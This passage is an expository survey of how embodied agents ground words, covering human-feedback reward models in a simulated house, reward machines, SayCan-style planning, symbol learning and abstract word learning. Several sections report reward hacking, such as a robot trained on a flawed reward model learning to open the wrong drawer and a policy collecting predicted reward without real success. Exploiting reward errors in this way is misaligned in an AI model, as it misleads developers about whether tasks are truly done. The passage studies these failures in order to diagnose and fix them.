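$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (U_1 - U_0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_T - U_{T-1}) = U_T - U_0.$$

An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the cup and putting it back, if the utility returns to the same value each time. The total is exact only if later rewards count in full, but the team used a discount factor of 0.96, which reduces the total in the example to about 1.61.

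Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could supervise live, so the team rebuilt the rooms from recorded episodes and replayed the setters' words and movements while the agent acted freely. The agent started from the cloned policy and kept learning from demonstrations as well as from the new reward.

### How the agents did with people

People interacting with the resulting agent judged it successful 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 92% of the human level in one place and 93% in another. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the cloned agent, which had stopped improving with further cloning. It also did better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for tasks involving movement than for answering questions.

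For comparison, the team trained other agents with scripted rewards on six kinds of test, such as lifting and counting. These agents did well on those tests but struggled when people gave the instructions. As with the helicopter in Hill and colleagues' simulated room, the agents may have learned only the program's criterion for "lift". The scripted instructions were also much less varied than human ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the rewards.

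"Human level" is a fairly low standard here. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the same team, describes a set of recorded situations from which an agent has to continue. Average human players succeeded in about 73% of them and experts in nearly all. Some players were clumsy with the controls, and some raters failed other players for minor faults. People also gave easier instructions to weaker agents, so live tests may understate the difference between good and poor agents.

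The team also repeated the whole process for one task, building towers. It collected episodes with the cloned agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected more episodes with the new agent and trained both again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second round's agent scored higher than people did.

### Where the judgements run out

A replayed setter cannot respond to the agent. If the instruction is "put the ball in the box" and there are two balls, the agent may ask "the white or the red one?" Raters mark this as a good question, so the reward model can reward the agent for asking it, but the agent gets no answer and can't learn how to use one. The team also experimented with setters trained to imitate people. Solvers trained with these did as well in live tests but worse on difficult recorded situations.

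Raters disagree and make mistakes. On reference episodes with known answers, they were close to 90% accurate, weighting successes and failures equally. Most of the episodes used for the reward model had a single rater, so disagreements about a word like "near" mostly went unrecorded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used 546,887 recordings from this line of work to train Flamingo, a model that takes images and text as input, to classify whether an agent had succeeded. The researchers settled disagreements between raters by majority vote, which gives "near" a definite boundary even though a large minority of raters may have drawn it elsewhere.

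People also find it easier to judge the next few seconds than a long plan. Moving a chair out of the way may look like a mistake to someone who has not seen what the agent needs behind it. The team warns that an agent may avoid such steps even when they are the only way to reach the goal. The discount factor probably makes this worse, since a reward 50 steps away counts for only 13% of its value.

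The preference training that developers use for chat models has some of the same weaknesses, but it has no equivalent of the Playhouse's virtual house. In its usual form, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. In the Playhouse, an agent's actions affect what it must do next. If it drops the cup behind a sofa, the cup stays there and the agent has to deal with that. Its use of words therefore has to fit the behaviour of objects as well as the opinions of raters, as functional grounding requires. The raters also watch what the agent did, so they are closer to the people in Silver and Sutton's example who taste the cake than to those who only read the recipe. But during RL the agent receives a model's prediction of the raters' verdict, which can be wrong.

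### When the reward model is wrong

A policy can learn to exploit such errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores images of a robot's behaviour against an instruction. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator itself supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

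Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for RL that keeps the policy close to where it started. If $p(o)$ is the initial probability of an outcome and $r(o)$ its average score, the best new policy produces it with a probability of roughly

$$p'(o) \propto p(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original. The initial rates below are approximately those in the experiment, while the scores are invented and $\beta$ is 0.5.

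| Outcome | Before | Score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.6 | 27% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.6 | 23% |
| Fails in another way | 69% | 0.2 | 50% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common, even though it never scores higher than success, because it scores higher than the failures it replaces, most of which involve little progress of any kind. A developer could easily miss the problem, since Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time and the robot's success rate was rising. But Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. From its rewards, the robot learned a lot about "open" and "drawer" but very little about "middle".

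Luo and colleagues largely fixed this by scoring each attempt again on images in which every object not named in the instruction is back in its original place. In these images, a robot that opened the wrong drawer appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points.

The wording of an instruction can mislead a reward model too. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same recordings with differently worded instructions. Three models, two of them also among those tested, had first checked that the meaning was unchanged. Some versions described a goal instead of an action. With these rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of the recordings a passing score under one wording and a failing score under another. GPT-5.1 did so for 30%, Claude Sonnet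 4.6 for 16%, and RoboReward-8B, a smaller model trained on scored recordings of robots, for 11%.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. When Luo and colleagues used RoboReward-8B to train their robot, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points. General-purpose training for robotics does not guarantee correct judgements either. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

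### Corrections that come with words

People can also correct an agent by telling it what went wrong, although current robot models often make little use of such feedback. *Spotter* (2026) tested two of these models on picking up objects in simulated kitchens. After a failed grasp, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, generated a new instruction telling the robot what to do differently. This helped only slightly more than trying again. One of the two robot models could not use instructions other than those in its training data.

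*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a person's takeover of the robot with an explanation such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". It uses both because the person's movements fit many explanations and the sentence doesn't specify how much tilt is too much. From these, a vision-language model writes a short program that specifies when the correction applies and what to penalise. The robot's own model then proposes several movements, and the system chooses the one with the lowest penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, physical robots made 61.0% progress on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The robot's model stays unchanged, so only the added program connects "upright" to the angle of the mug.

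A robot can also learn from a person's takeover without copying it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward. This avoids relying on the person's movements, which *ROVE* (2026) says are often hesitant or mistaken when people control humanoid robots.

The explanation may be false. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, studied an agent in ALFWorld, the household described in text, that receives corrections about where things are. It can accept a correction, reject it, ask the speaker or look for itself, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. In one example, a simulated speaker says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent gives this a 50% chance of being true, and a wrong decision costs 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking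 costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the agent opens the cabinet. It finds a bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the correction.

The agent always reached the right decision when it looked, but the set-up guaranteed this because ALFWorld lists everything in an open cabinet. A version that also used where objects had usually been during training needed less checking but made four mistakes in each of two sets of tests. All the speakers were simulated, so the study provides little evidence of how people would react to being checked. Still, the agent treats "the saltshaker is in the cabinet" as a claim it can test, which is a use of words that copying would not teach.

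### Models as teachers

Because human judgements are expensive to collect, researchers increasingly use models to provide them. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *VLM-AR3L* (2026), a vision-language model labels which observations are closer to a goal, and these labels train a reward model that compares consecutive observations for progress or regression. This resembles the Playhouse method, with a model in place of the human raters. VLM-AR3L did better than earlier methods that derived rewards from vision-language models in several environments, including the video game Minecraft.

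A model can also suggest what to do. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, train a small policy that asks a vision-language model for help only when it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the policy's probabilities:

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{a} \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. This is 0 when the policy is sure of one action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. Above a fixed threshold, the agent carries out the teacher's suggestion. It learns to copy these suggestions by cloning and learns from its own actions by RL. After training, it acts without the teacher.

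One of their tasks is to choose the card whose suit matches another card, with a reward only after five correct choices in a row. Ordinary RL almost never succeeded, and neither did the teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, when it played alone. The agent it taught scored perfectly, although it had asked for help on only about 13% of its training steps. The teacher's suggestions were apparently good enough to lead the agent to some rewards, from which it could learn the rest.

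A model's skill at a task was a poor predictor of how well it taught an agent. In an arithmetic game, Gemma3-27B played much worse than Qwen, yet the agent it taught reached the highest possible score, while the agent Qwen taught scored zero. Random advice either didn't help or did harm. Agents that followed suggestions without also learning to copy them did much worse, even when the suggestions came from a program with access to the right actions. In an object-fetching task, Qwen still did better alone than the agent it had taught. Each result is based on three training runs.

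*ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to teach a vision-language-action model. The teacher breaks a task into instructions such as "Left arm: Grasp red block", reviews the student's proposed movements and corrects them where necessary. After each round, the student trains on the corrections that worked and on its own successful movements, including those from episodes that failed overall. It also trains on what it did after getting control back, because without this training it may undo the correction and repeat its mistake. On ten tasks, teacher and student together succeeded 49.4% of the time. When packing objects into a box, they succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, compared with published success rates of 0% for the language model GPT-6 Astra and 2.67% for the robot model π0.5, each working alone.

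Cai and colleagues revise the language model's prompts after each round but keep its parameters fixed. The outcome of a grasp can therefore change how the student processes "red block", but not the teacher's internal representation of those words. The teacher also directs the student during the test, so the results do not show how much the student could do alone.

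## Combining simple concepts and skills into longer tasks

The teacher in Cai and colleagues' work could direct a robot because it divided each task into instructions that the robot could already attempt. An agent that has learned "red", "key" and "grasp" separately also needs its task divided before it can fetch the red key and then open the door. GLAM's agent had no such help and mostly failed when told to pick up one object and then another. Researchers have tried writing the whole task in a formal language, having a language model choose each step, and working out what each skill requires and changes.

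### Writing a task as a reward machine

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) taught agents basic concepts from labelled recordings and then combined them using logic. Each concept is a proposition, a statement that is true or false at any moment, such as "the agent is at a red object". A neural network called the labelling function learns from the recordings which propositions are true in which situations. A person can then describe a new task using these propositions, and the agent learns it by RL without a hand-programmed reward.

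The description takes the form of a reward machine, which consists of a few states connected by arrows. Each arrow has a reward and a condition built from propositions with "and", "or" and "not". After every action, a program looks for an arrow out of the current state whose condition is true, follows it and gives the agent its reward. If there is none, the state stays the same and the reward is 0. Formally, if $u$ is the current state and $\omega$ is the set of true propositions, two functions give the next state and the reward:

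$$u' = \delta_u(u, \omega), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, \omega).$$

A machine for "fetch the red key, then open the door" needs only three propositions: *red* (the agent is holding something red), *key* (it is holding a key) and *open* (the door is open). If the agent can hold only one thing at a time, *red* and *key* are both true only when it holds a red key.

```
A: start  --[red and key; reward 0]-->  B: key fetched  --[open; reward 1]-->  C: finished
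```

In this run, the agent first picks up the wrong key.

| Action | True propositions | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a blue key | key | A | 0 |
| Drops it | none | A | 0 |
| Picks up the red key | red, key | B | 0 |
| Walks to the door | red, key | B | 0 |
| Opens the door | red, key, open | C | 1 |

The policy receives the machine's state as well as the observation, so it does not have to remember whether it has fetched the key. A task written in a formal language is precise, but it may not be the task its writer intended. This machine, for example, has an easily missed flaw. If the door is already open, the agent collects its reward one step after picking up the key, without opening anything.

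During training, the agent scores its own behaviour, because the machine uses the labelling function's outputs. If the function labels an orange key as red, the agent can fetch that key, open the door and give itself the full reward.

### Combining value functions

An agent might never reach the door by chance, so Li and colleagues add small rewards for progress. From the same recordings, the agent learns two value functions for each proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. A value near 1 means that the agent could do so soon. The value of "red and key" is the lower of the two separate values, and the value of "red or key" is the higher. The value of being in situation $s$ and machine state $u$ is then roughly

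$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{(u',\,\varphi,\,r)} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big),$$

where each arrow leads to a state $u'$ and has a condition $\varphi$ and a reward $r$. The term $v(u')$ is a rough estimate of what the next machine state is worth, wherever the agent happens to be.

Suppose the agent is in state A, with a value of 0.8 for *red* and 0.6 for *key*. The lower value is 0.6. With the settings Li and colleagues used for their grid world, $\gamma$ is 0.97 and $v(B)$ is about 0.74, so the total is $0.6 \times 0.97 \times 0.74$, or 0.43. If the agent moves closer to the keys and the value for *key* rises to 0.7, the total rises to 0.50 and the agent receives a bonus of 0.07. As in the Playhouse, the agent earns nothing overall by going back and forth.

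This greatly reduces how much the agent has to learn. Five propositions can form $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) logically different conditions, but the agent needs only ten value functions to estimate all of them. The estimates are crude, however. If a red ball and a blue key are next to the agent, the values for "red" and "key" are both high, even if the only red key is far away or does not exist. The rule for "and" can therefore overestimate a condition's value, while the rule for "or" can underestimate it. Such errors may send the agent in the wrong direction during training, but the machine still determines what counts as success.

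### What composition gained over end-to-end learning

Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes, and they recorded 5,000 runs of random actions in it. In DrawerWorld, a robot gripper handles three boxes and two drawers. They made 350 recordings while steering the gripper by hand, and in each they deliberately handled at most one box.

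For comparison, they trained three end-to-end networks on the same recordings. One received a whole formal instruction and learned to copy the recorded actions. The other two were trained with the test tasks specified in advance. One of these learned to predict the tasks' rewards, and the other learned to copy the recordings that had earned any reward. The table shows the average total reward for each method, including a version of the new method without the bonuses for progress.

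| Task | Full method | No bonuses | Best end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects in a set order of colours | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
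| Find the green box, in a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recording showed this. The network that predicted rewards did particularly badly in DrawerWorld. The policy trained on its predictions collected high predicted rewards but almost no real ones.

This is strong evidence that composition helps when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end systems with enormous datasets, and composition had an advantage in the comparison because a person supplied the logical structure of each task. The labelling function also had little sensory input to sort, because each grid square came with its colour and shape already encoded and the robot received the positions of objects as numbers. The agent still needed 2.5 to 20 million practice steps for each new task.

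A language model can write the machine instead of a person. When Li and colleagues described the four GeoGrid tasks in English, OpenAI's o3 produced a correct machine in all five attempts at each task. GPT-4o failed every time on the task with six objects, though each of those machines had only one wrong arrow. The language model needed no experience of the grid because the labelling function connected its symbols to the world.

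### Letting a language model choose the next skill

A reward machine specifies a task but leaves the agent to learn every movement. Hierarchical control instead divides the agent into levels. The upper level chooses a skill, such as "pick up the red key", and the lower level turns it into motor commands. If opening the door takes 400 motor commands but only four skills, the upper level has to make four decisions. It can also reuse the same skills in other tasks.

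Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model as the upper level of SayCan, Google's kitchen robot system. A language model that hears about a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the robot has none. SayCan therefore makes the model score a fixed list of skills. Since the most sensible skill may still be impossible at that moment, the system multiplies two probabilities:

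$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{present state}).$$

The first comes from the language model and the second from a value function trained with RL. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0 and later rewards count in full, the value of a situation is the probability of succeeding from it.

Suppose the robot stands at a locked door and the red key lies across the room. These numbers are invented.

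| Skill | Useful | Succeeds now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Pick up the red key | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Go to the red key | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Go to the sponge | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The language model gives opening the door a higher score, but the robot goes to the key. The system adds "go to the key" to the prompt and scores every skill again. Picking up the key is now likely to succeed, so it will probably score highest next. The process continues until the highest-scoring option is "done".

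Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%. Without the estimates of success, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The difference was greatest for instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the task might already be partly complete. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the estimates.

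SayCan accepts ordinary English and needs no training for a new combination of skills, which is its main advantage over a reward machine. Versions of this arrangement are still used. For example, Gemini Pro gives instructions to SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games. But SayCan estimates only whether the next skill will succeed, not whether it will make a later one impossible. It also adds each skill to the prompt whether or not the skill worked, so it may continue as if the robot still held a key it has dropped.

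### Deriving symbols from skills

To plan further ahead, an agent needs to know what each skill will change. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start with the skills and ask which symbols an agent needs in order to plan with them. They define a symbol as a name for a set of situations and a test for whether the current situation is in that set. "Holding the key", for example, covers every situation in which the key is in the gripper, wherever the robot is standing.

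The symbols an agent needs are those that describe where each skill can start, called its precondition, and what it brings about, called its effect. Let $I_k$ be the situations in which the $k$-th skill of a plan can start, and $Z_k$ those in which the agent might be after $k$ skills. The plan is certain to be executable only if

$$Z_0 \subseteq I_1, \quad Z_1 \subseteq I_2, \quad Z_2 \subseteq I_3, \dots$$

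It is not enough for the sets to overlap. If "go to the door" may leave the robot anywhere within a metre of the door, but "unlock" works only from within half a metre, the plan may fail. (A second version of the theory replaces certainty with probabilities.)

Konidaris and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fetch a key to open a lock, first on a small grid, then on a large grid, and then as a real robot. The skills are much harder to build for the robot, but once they exist, the agent can plan in all three cases using only the same four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, is at the lock, holds the key, and has opened the lock.

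They also had a two-armed robot learn its own symbols. It had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard, and it could open neither while holding the bottle. A bright light in the cupboard prevented it from seeing inside, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. The robot learned a symbolic description of the task from 167 executions of skills that people had programmed. A standard planner used this description to find plans in 4 or 5 milliseconds. The robot started at the cooler and opened it, but left the bottle inside while it went to switch off the light and open the cupboard. Then it returned for the bottle. A system that scored one step at a time might well have picked up the bottle first and then been unable to open the cupboard.

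These symbols are functionally grounded almost by definition, since they exist only because they matter to what the robot can do. But they do not come with words. The robot's program gave them names such as "symbol4", and the researchers had to inspect images to see that this one meant the cupboard was closed. The symbols were also specific to the task. The robot had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be there. That inference would no longer hold if a third container were added.

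A robot can instead start with known symbols and learn skills that connect them, as in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022). One such skill begins with an empty hand and ends with the robot grasping a stick. The paper suggests that a robot might eventually alternate between using symbols to learn skills and using skills to learn symbols.

### When a symbol is missing

A planner can't take into account a fact for which it has no symbol. For example, if it represents only that the robot needs a key to unlock a door, its plan will fail whenever the key is the wrong colour, and it won't be able to represent the reason.

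*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses such failures to find missing predicates, which are propositions with gaps for objects, such as "*x* fits *y*". The system starts with no predicates. When the same skill succeeds once and fails once, although the current description predicted success both times, the system shows a vision-language model images of both attempts and prompts it for a predicate that distinguishes them. It keeps the new predicate only if the predicate also helps to explain the other recorded attempts. In the door example, the model might produce "the key matches the lock".

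Unlike the symbols that Konidaris and colleagues' robot learned, these predicates have English names. The same kind of model also judges from images whether each predicate is true, so their grounding depends partly on what that model learned before it was used with the robot. But the robot's own successes and failures determine which words it needs.

Sometimes the missing fact is about the past. *PDDL-ART* (2026) gives the example of an oil change, where the cap is fastened to the engine both before and after. A planner that tracks only whether the cap is fastened could treat the task as already done. It needs another predicate to record that the robot has opened the cap at least once. A reward machine can store such facts in its state, but its designer has to anticipate them.

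### Checking plans before carrying them out

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with symbolic preconditions in two simulated households, VirtualHome and a visual version of ALFWorld. First, a vision-language model explores the rooms and records relevant facts, such as which container holds the apple. A language model then writes a plan, while a program blocks every token that could not be part of an action whose preconditions are met. For example, the model cannot write "unlock the door" if the agent is not holding the key. After each complete action, the program updates the facts. A search procedure compares many possible continuations, because a plan can be executable and still make no progress, such as opening and closing a fridge.

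This table gives success rates for a model with 27 billion parameters, which always started from the same recorded facts.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| With preconditions | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| With search | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| With both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

With the full method, even a 4-billion-parameter model reached 94.5% and 90.3%. Gemini-3-Flash, choosing one action at a time from images, reached 91.0% and 50.8%. Most of the remaining failures occurred before planning began, for example when the model overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop.

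These results make a good case for checking preconditions, but the planner had a symbolic model of how actions work and the agents it was compared with did not. It also read each goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotation, so the experiment did not test whether it could understand instructions in English. A plan is guaranteed to work only if the symbolic model is correct and the agent has identified the right objects.

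The guarantee does not cover failures in execution, such as a grasp that slips, either. The 27-billion-parameter model's successful plans in ALFWorld had eight actions on average and up to 30. If each action succeeded 95% of the time and nothing corrected the failures, a plan with eight actions would succeed 66% of the time and one with 30 only 21%. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers to SayCan, it planned all 21 of the new tasks correctly but carried out only 33% of them. A planner can reduce such failures by checking the result of each skill and planning again, but Albinhassan and colleagues' agent settles its whole plan before it acts.

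### Should words be allowed to change perception?

All these methods depend on turning sensory input into a few discrete facts. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, argues that training on language should never alter the part of a system that extracts these facts. In Fang's experiments, a network assigned each view of an object to one of 64 internal symbols. When training the network to name the objects also adjusted the symbols, it usually ended up using only about two of them. Changes to the training method kept more symbols in use, but the network then named at most 9.4% of objects correctly, compared with 2.8% by chance.

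Fang solves this by keeping the symbols fixed and counting which label occurs most often with each. If symbol 17 usually appears alongside "red cube", it comes to mean "red cube". Combined with a procedure that splits symbols covering several kinds of object, this method gave the right label 79% to 100% of the time.

The results support a much narrower conclusion than Fang draws. All the failures involved variants of a single technique for producing discrete symbols, in simple scenes with a scripted teacher. Fang's solution worked perfectly with CLIP, an image network trained on captioned pictures, so language had already shaped CLIP's perception without apparent harm. Li and colleagues' labelling function also worked well, even though it learned its true-or-false judgements directly from labels. Fixed symbols may be a sensible precaution with the technique Fang tested, but there is little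 reason to protect perception from language in general.

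## Learning abstract words from words already grounded

Rewards for handling objects give an agent no obvious way to learn a word like "promise", because a promise isn't an object it can handle. Grounding transfer might help, because a description can connect a new word to the world through words the agent has already learned. In Harnad's standard example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then pick out the first zebra she sees. Cangelosi and Harnad hold in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* that the same process, repeated often enough, leads from "horse" and "striped" to "goodness" and "truth".

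The zebra is an easy case because zebras are visible, so the child only has to learn from the description what to look for.

### Toil and theft among the mushrooms

Cangelosi and Harnad compared learning by trial with learning from others in a simulated world of 400 squares and 40 mushrooms. A small neural network controls each forager, which should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark it and come back later. The mushrooms' three other features are irrelevant. As a forager acts on a mushroom, it emits a matching call: EAT, MARK or RETURN.

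All the foragers first learned to eat and mark from the features of the mushrooms. They then learned when to return in one of two ways. Foragers in the "toil" group still received the features. Those in the "theft" group received only another forager's calls, so they had to learn that EAT and MARK together mean RETURN. (The name is a joke, since the victim of the theft loses nothing.)

The best foragers in the theft group correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, compared with 44.1 in the toil group. In another experiment, half of each population learned by toil and half by theft, and only the 20 most successful foragers reproduced. In fewer than ten generations, all the foragers were theft learners.

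Cangelosi and Harnad call toil "trial and error", but the training algorithm compared every output with the correct one, which makes it closer to behavioural cloning than to reinforcement learning. The thieves received the same corrections, so they didn't learn from a description alone. They probably did better because the calls left out irrelevant features, whereas a toiler had to find the two relevant features among five. The simulation reasonably illustrates how other people's words save effort. But the thieves still relied on calls while they foraged, so their score does not show that they could recognise the right mushrooms by sight, as the child recognises the zebra.

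Mushrooms worth returning to were further from the other kinds in the internal states of the thieves' networks than in those of the toilers'. Their distance from mushrooms that were only edible, for example, was 1.25 for the thieves and 1.10 for the toilers. Cangelosi and Harnad conclude that hearsay can change how the world looks to the hearer. However, the thieves' figures seem to come from their responses to calls, so they are weak evidence of how mushrooms looked to the thieves.

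### How many words need direct grounding

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) examines how many words a learner needs to know before definitions can supply the rest. It treats four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Suppose a dictionary defines "horse" as an animal with hooves and "hoof" as the foot of a horse. A reader must already know one of these words to learn the other from the dictionary. A grounding set is a set of known words that breaks every such circle, so that the reader can learn all the remaining words by looking them up in the right order. A minimal grounding set is the smallest such set.

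To find one, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed the words that no definition uses, then the words used only in the definitions of those removed words, and so on until no more could be removed. This left about a tenth of the dictionary, which they call the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Minimal grounding set | Share of words |
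|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The search is so hard that the last two sets are only close to the minimum, even after several days of computing. Each dictionary also has a huge number of minimal sets, so learners don't all have to start with the same words.

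These figures describe dictionaries and don't show how people learn. The analysis used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered list of content words, leaving out words such as "if". It also assumed that anyone who knows the words in a definition understands the definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people almost certainly don't learn one minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions. They expect people to mix the two throughout life. They found that kernel words tend to be more common than other words and that people tend to learn them earlier. This fits the idea that kernel words come first, although people might learn common words early for other reasons.

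A designer who wants words that a robot can learn directly may need a considerably larger set than the minimal ones. A word gets into a minimal set because definitions depend on it, whether or not a robot could learn it by looking and grasping. Over half of each minimal set came from the core, a densely connected part of the kernel whose words are less concrete than the rest of the kernel. The core words in the minimal sets were even less concrete than core words picked at random.

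### Robots that learned "accept" and "use"

*A Review of Abstract Concept Learning in Embodied Agents and Robots* (Cangelosi and Stramandinoli, 2018) describes experiments in which iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, learned words from descriptions. In a simulation, the robot first learned to connect seven words, including "push", "pull", "grasp" and "smile", to movements. The researchers then gave it the description "receive is push, grasp and pull". Its network computed and stored the movement for each of the three known words, then was trained to produce those movements when given the word "receive". The robot therefore made its own training data from the description, and nobody had to demonstrate receiving. It later learned that "accept is receive and smile".

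This is a very pure example of grounding transfer, and it also shows how much a description can leave out. In these experiments, "smile" was only a facial movement. A person can accept a present without smiling, or accept an apology without reaching for anything.

"Use" is harder to define by a fixed sequence, because using a knife and using a brush have no movement in common. Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi (2016), in *Making sense of words*, trained an iCub in three stages. It first learned to recognise twelve tools and perform twelve actions, such as chopping (pushing and pulling several times). It then learned commands such as "chop with knife", and finally commands such as "use a knife", which required the action that went with the tool. The word "use" went with six repeated actions, and "make" with six actions performed once.

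The robot learned to follow the commands, but a further test casts doubt on whether it learned what the verbs meant. When it saw a knife and received a command to draw with it, or to use a hammer, its network's internal activity resembled that for chopping. Stramandinoli and colleagues conclude that what the robot sees outweighs what it hears, and compare this with findings about people. A simpler explanation is that each tool had only one action in training, so the robot could choose the right action by looking at the tool and ignoring the verb. To learn "use" properly, it would need tools with several uses, such as a knife that can cut bread or spread butter, and a goal that determines which use is appropriate.

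A language model can now write the descriptions, much as o3 wrote task descriptions for Li and colleagues' agent. Harnad accepts that language models can teach learners whose basic words are already grounded.

Transfer between words is less certain when the learner is a language model. GLAM's agent, for example, could not apply what it had learned about "pick up" to "take". If practice with one word does not help an agent use a synonym, there is little reason to expect it to help with a word several definitions away without further training.

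### "Not", "seven" and "fair"

Function words such as "not" hold descriptions together, and Harnad thinks they need no grounding. But a learner who doesn't understand "not" will misread any definition that contains it, so an agent has to learn the word somehow. It can do so from reward, as in Hill and colleagues' experiments with negated instructions. The agent learns how "not" changes what counts as success, rather than matching the word to something in the room.

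Defining "seven" as "one more than six" is useful only to someone who can count. Cangelosi and Stramandinoli describe a simulated robot that learned to count objects more accurately when it also received a tutor's gestures. The gestures helped only if the hand pointed at each object in turn. When the hand swung back and forth in time with the numbers, the robot's network learned to count the swings and ignored the objects.

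In another experiment, robots learned the number words up to ten, some with finger movements and some without. Only the robots that used their fingers developed internal states in which "one" was close to "two" and far from the higher numbers. This is good evidence that fingers help a small network with little data, but not that number words require fingers. The order may partly reflect similarities between the finger positions for neighbouring numbers.

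The word "fair" is hard to ground partly because it is hard to define. An agent that knows "equal" and "share" could learn that a fair division gives everyone an equal share, and a program could easily reward it for dividing a cake that way. But people also call it fair to give more to someone who is hungrier or who baked the cake, and they disagree about when. Whoever writes the reward has to decide in advance, and the agent learns that person's rule. Human judges would provide a wider range of cases, but the agent would still need to find out why they disagree.

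### What abstract words might rest on

Psychologists have the same difficulty explaining how people understand such words. According to the Words As social Tools theory, other people matter more for abstract words than for concrete ones. *A Future of Words* explains that instances of fairness share few visible features, so learners need others to tell them what connects them. The paper also reports that the part of the brain's motor system that controls the mouth becomes active when people process abstract words. This fits the theory, since people may be talking to themselves or preparing to ask someone, but inner speech could accompany a word without being the source of its meaning.

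A second theory gives the main role to emotions and bodily states. *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception* reports that the right anterior insula, a brain region involved in sensing the body's internal state, causally supports the emotional and social sides of abstract words. Causal evidence is stronger than a correlation with brain activity. However, this evidence concerns only emotional and social content, and a word like "seven" presumably has little of either.

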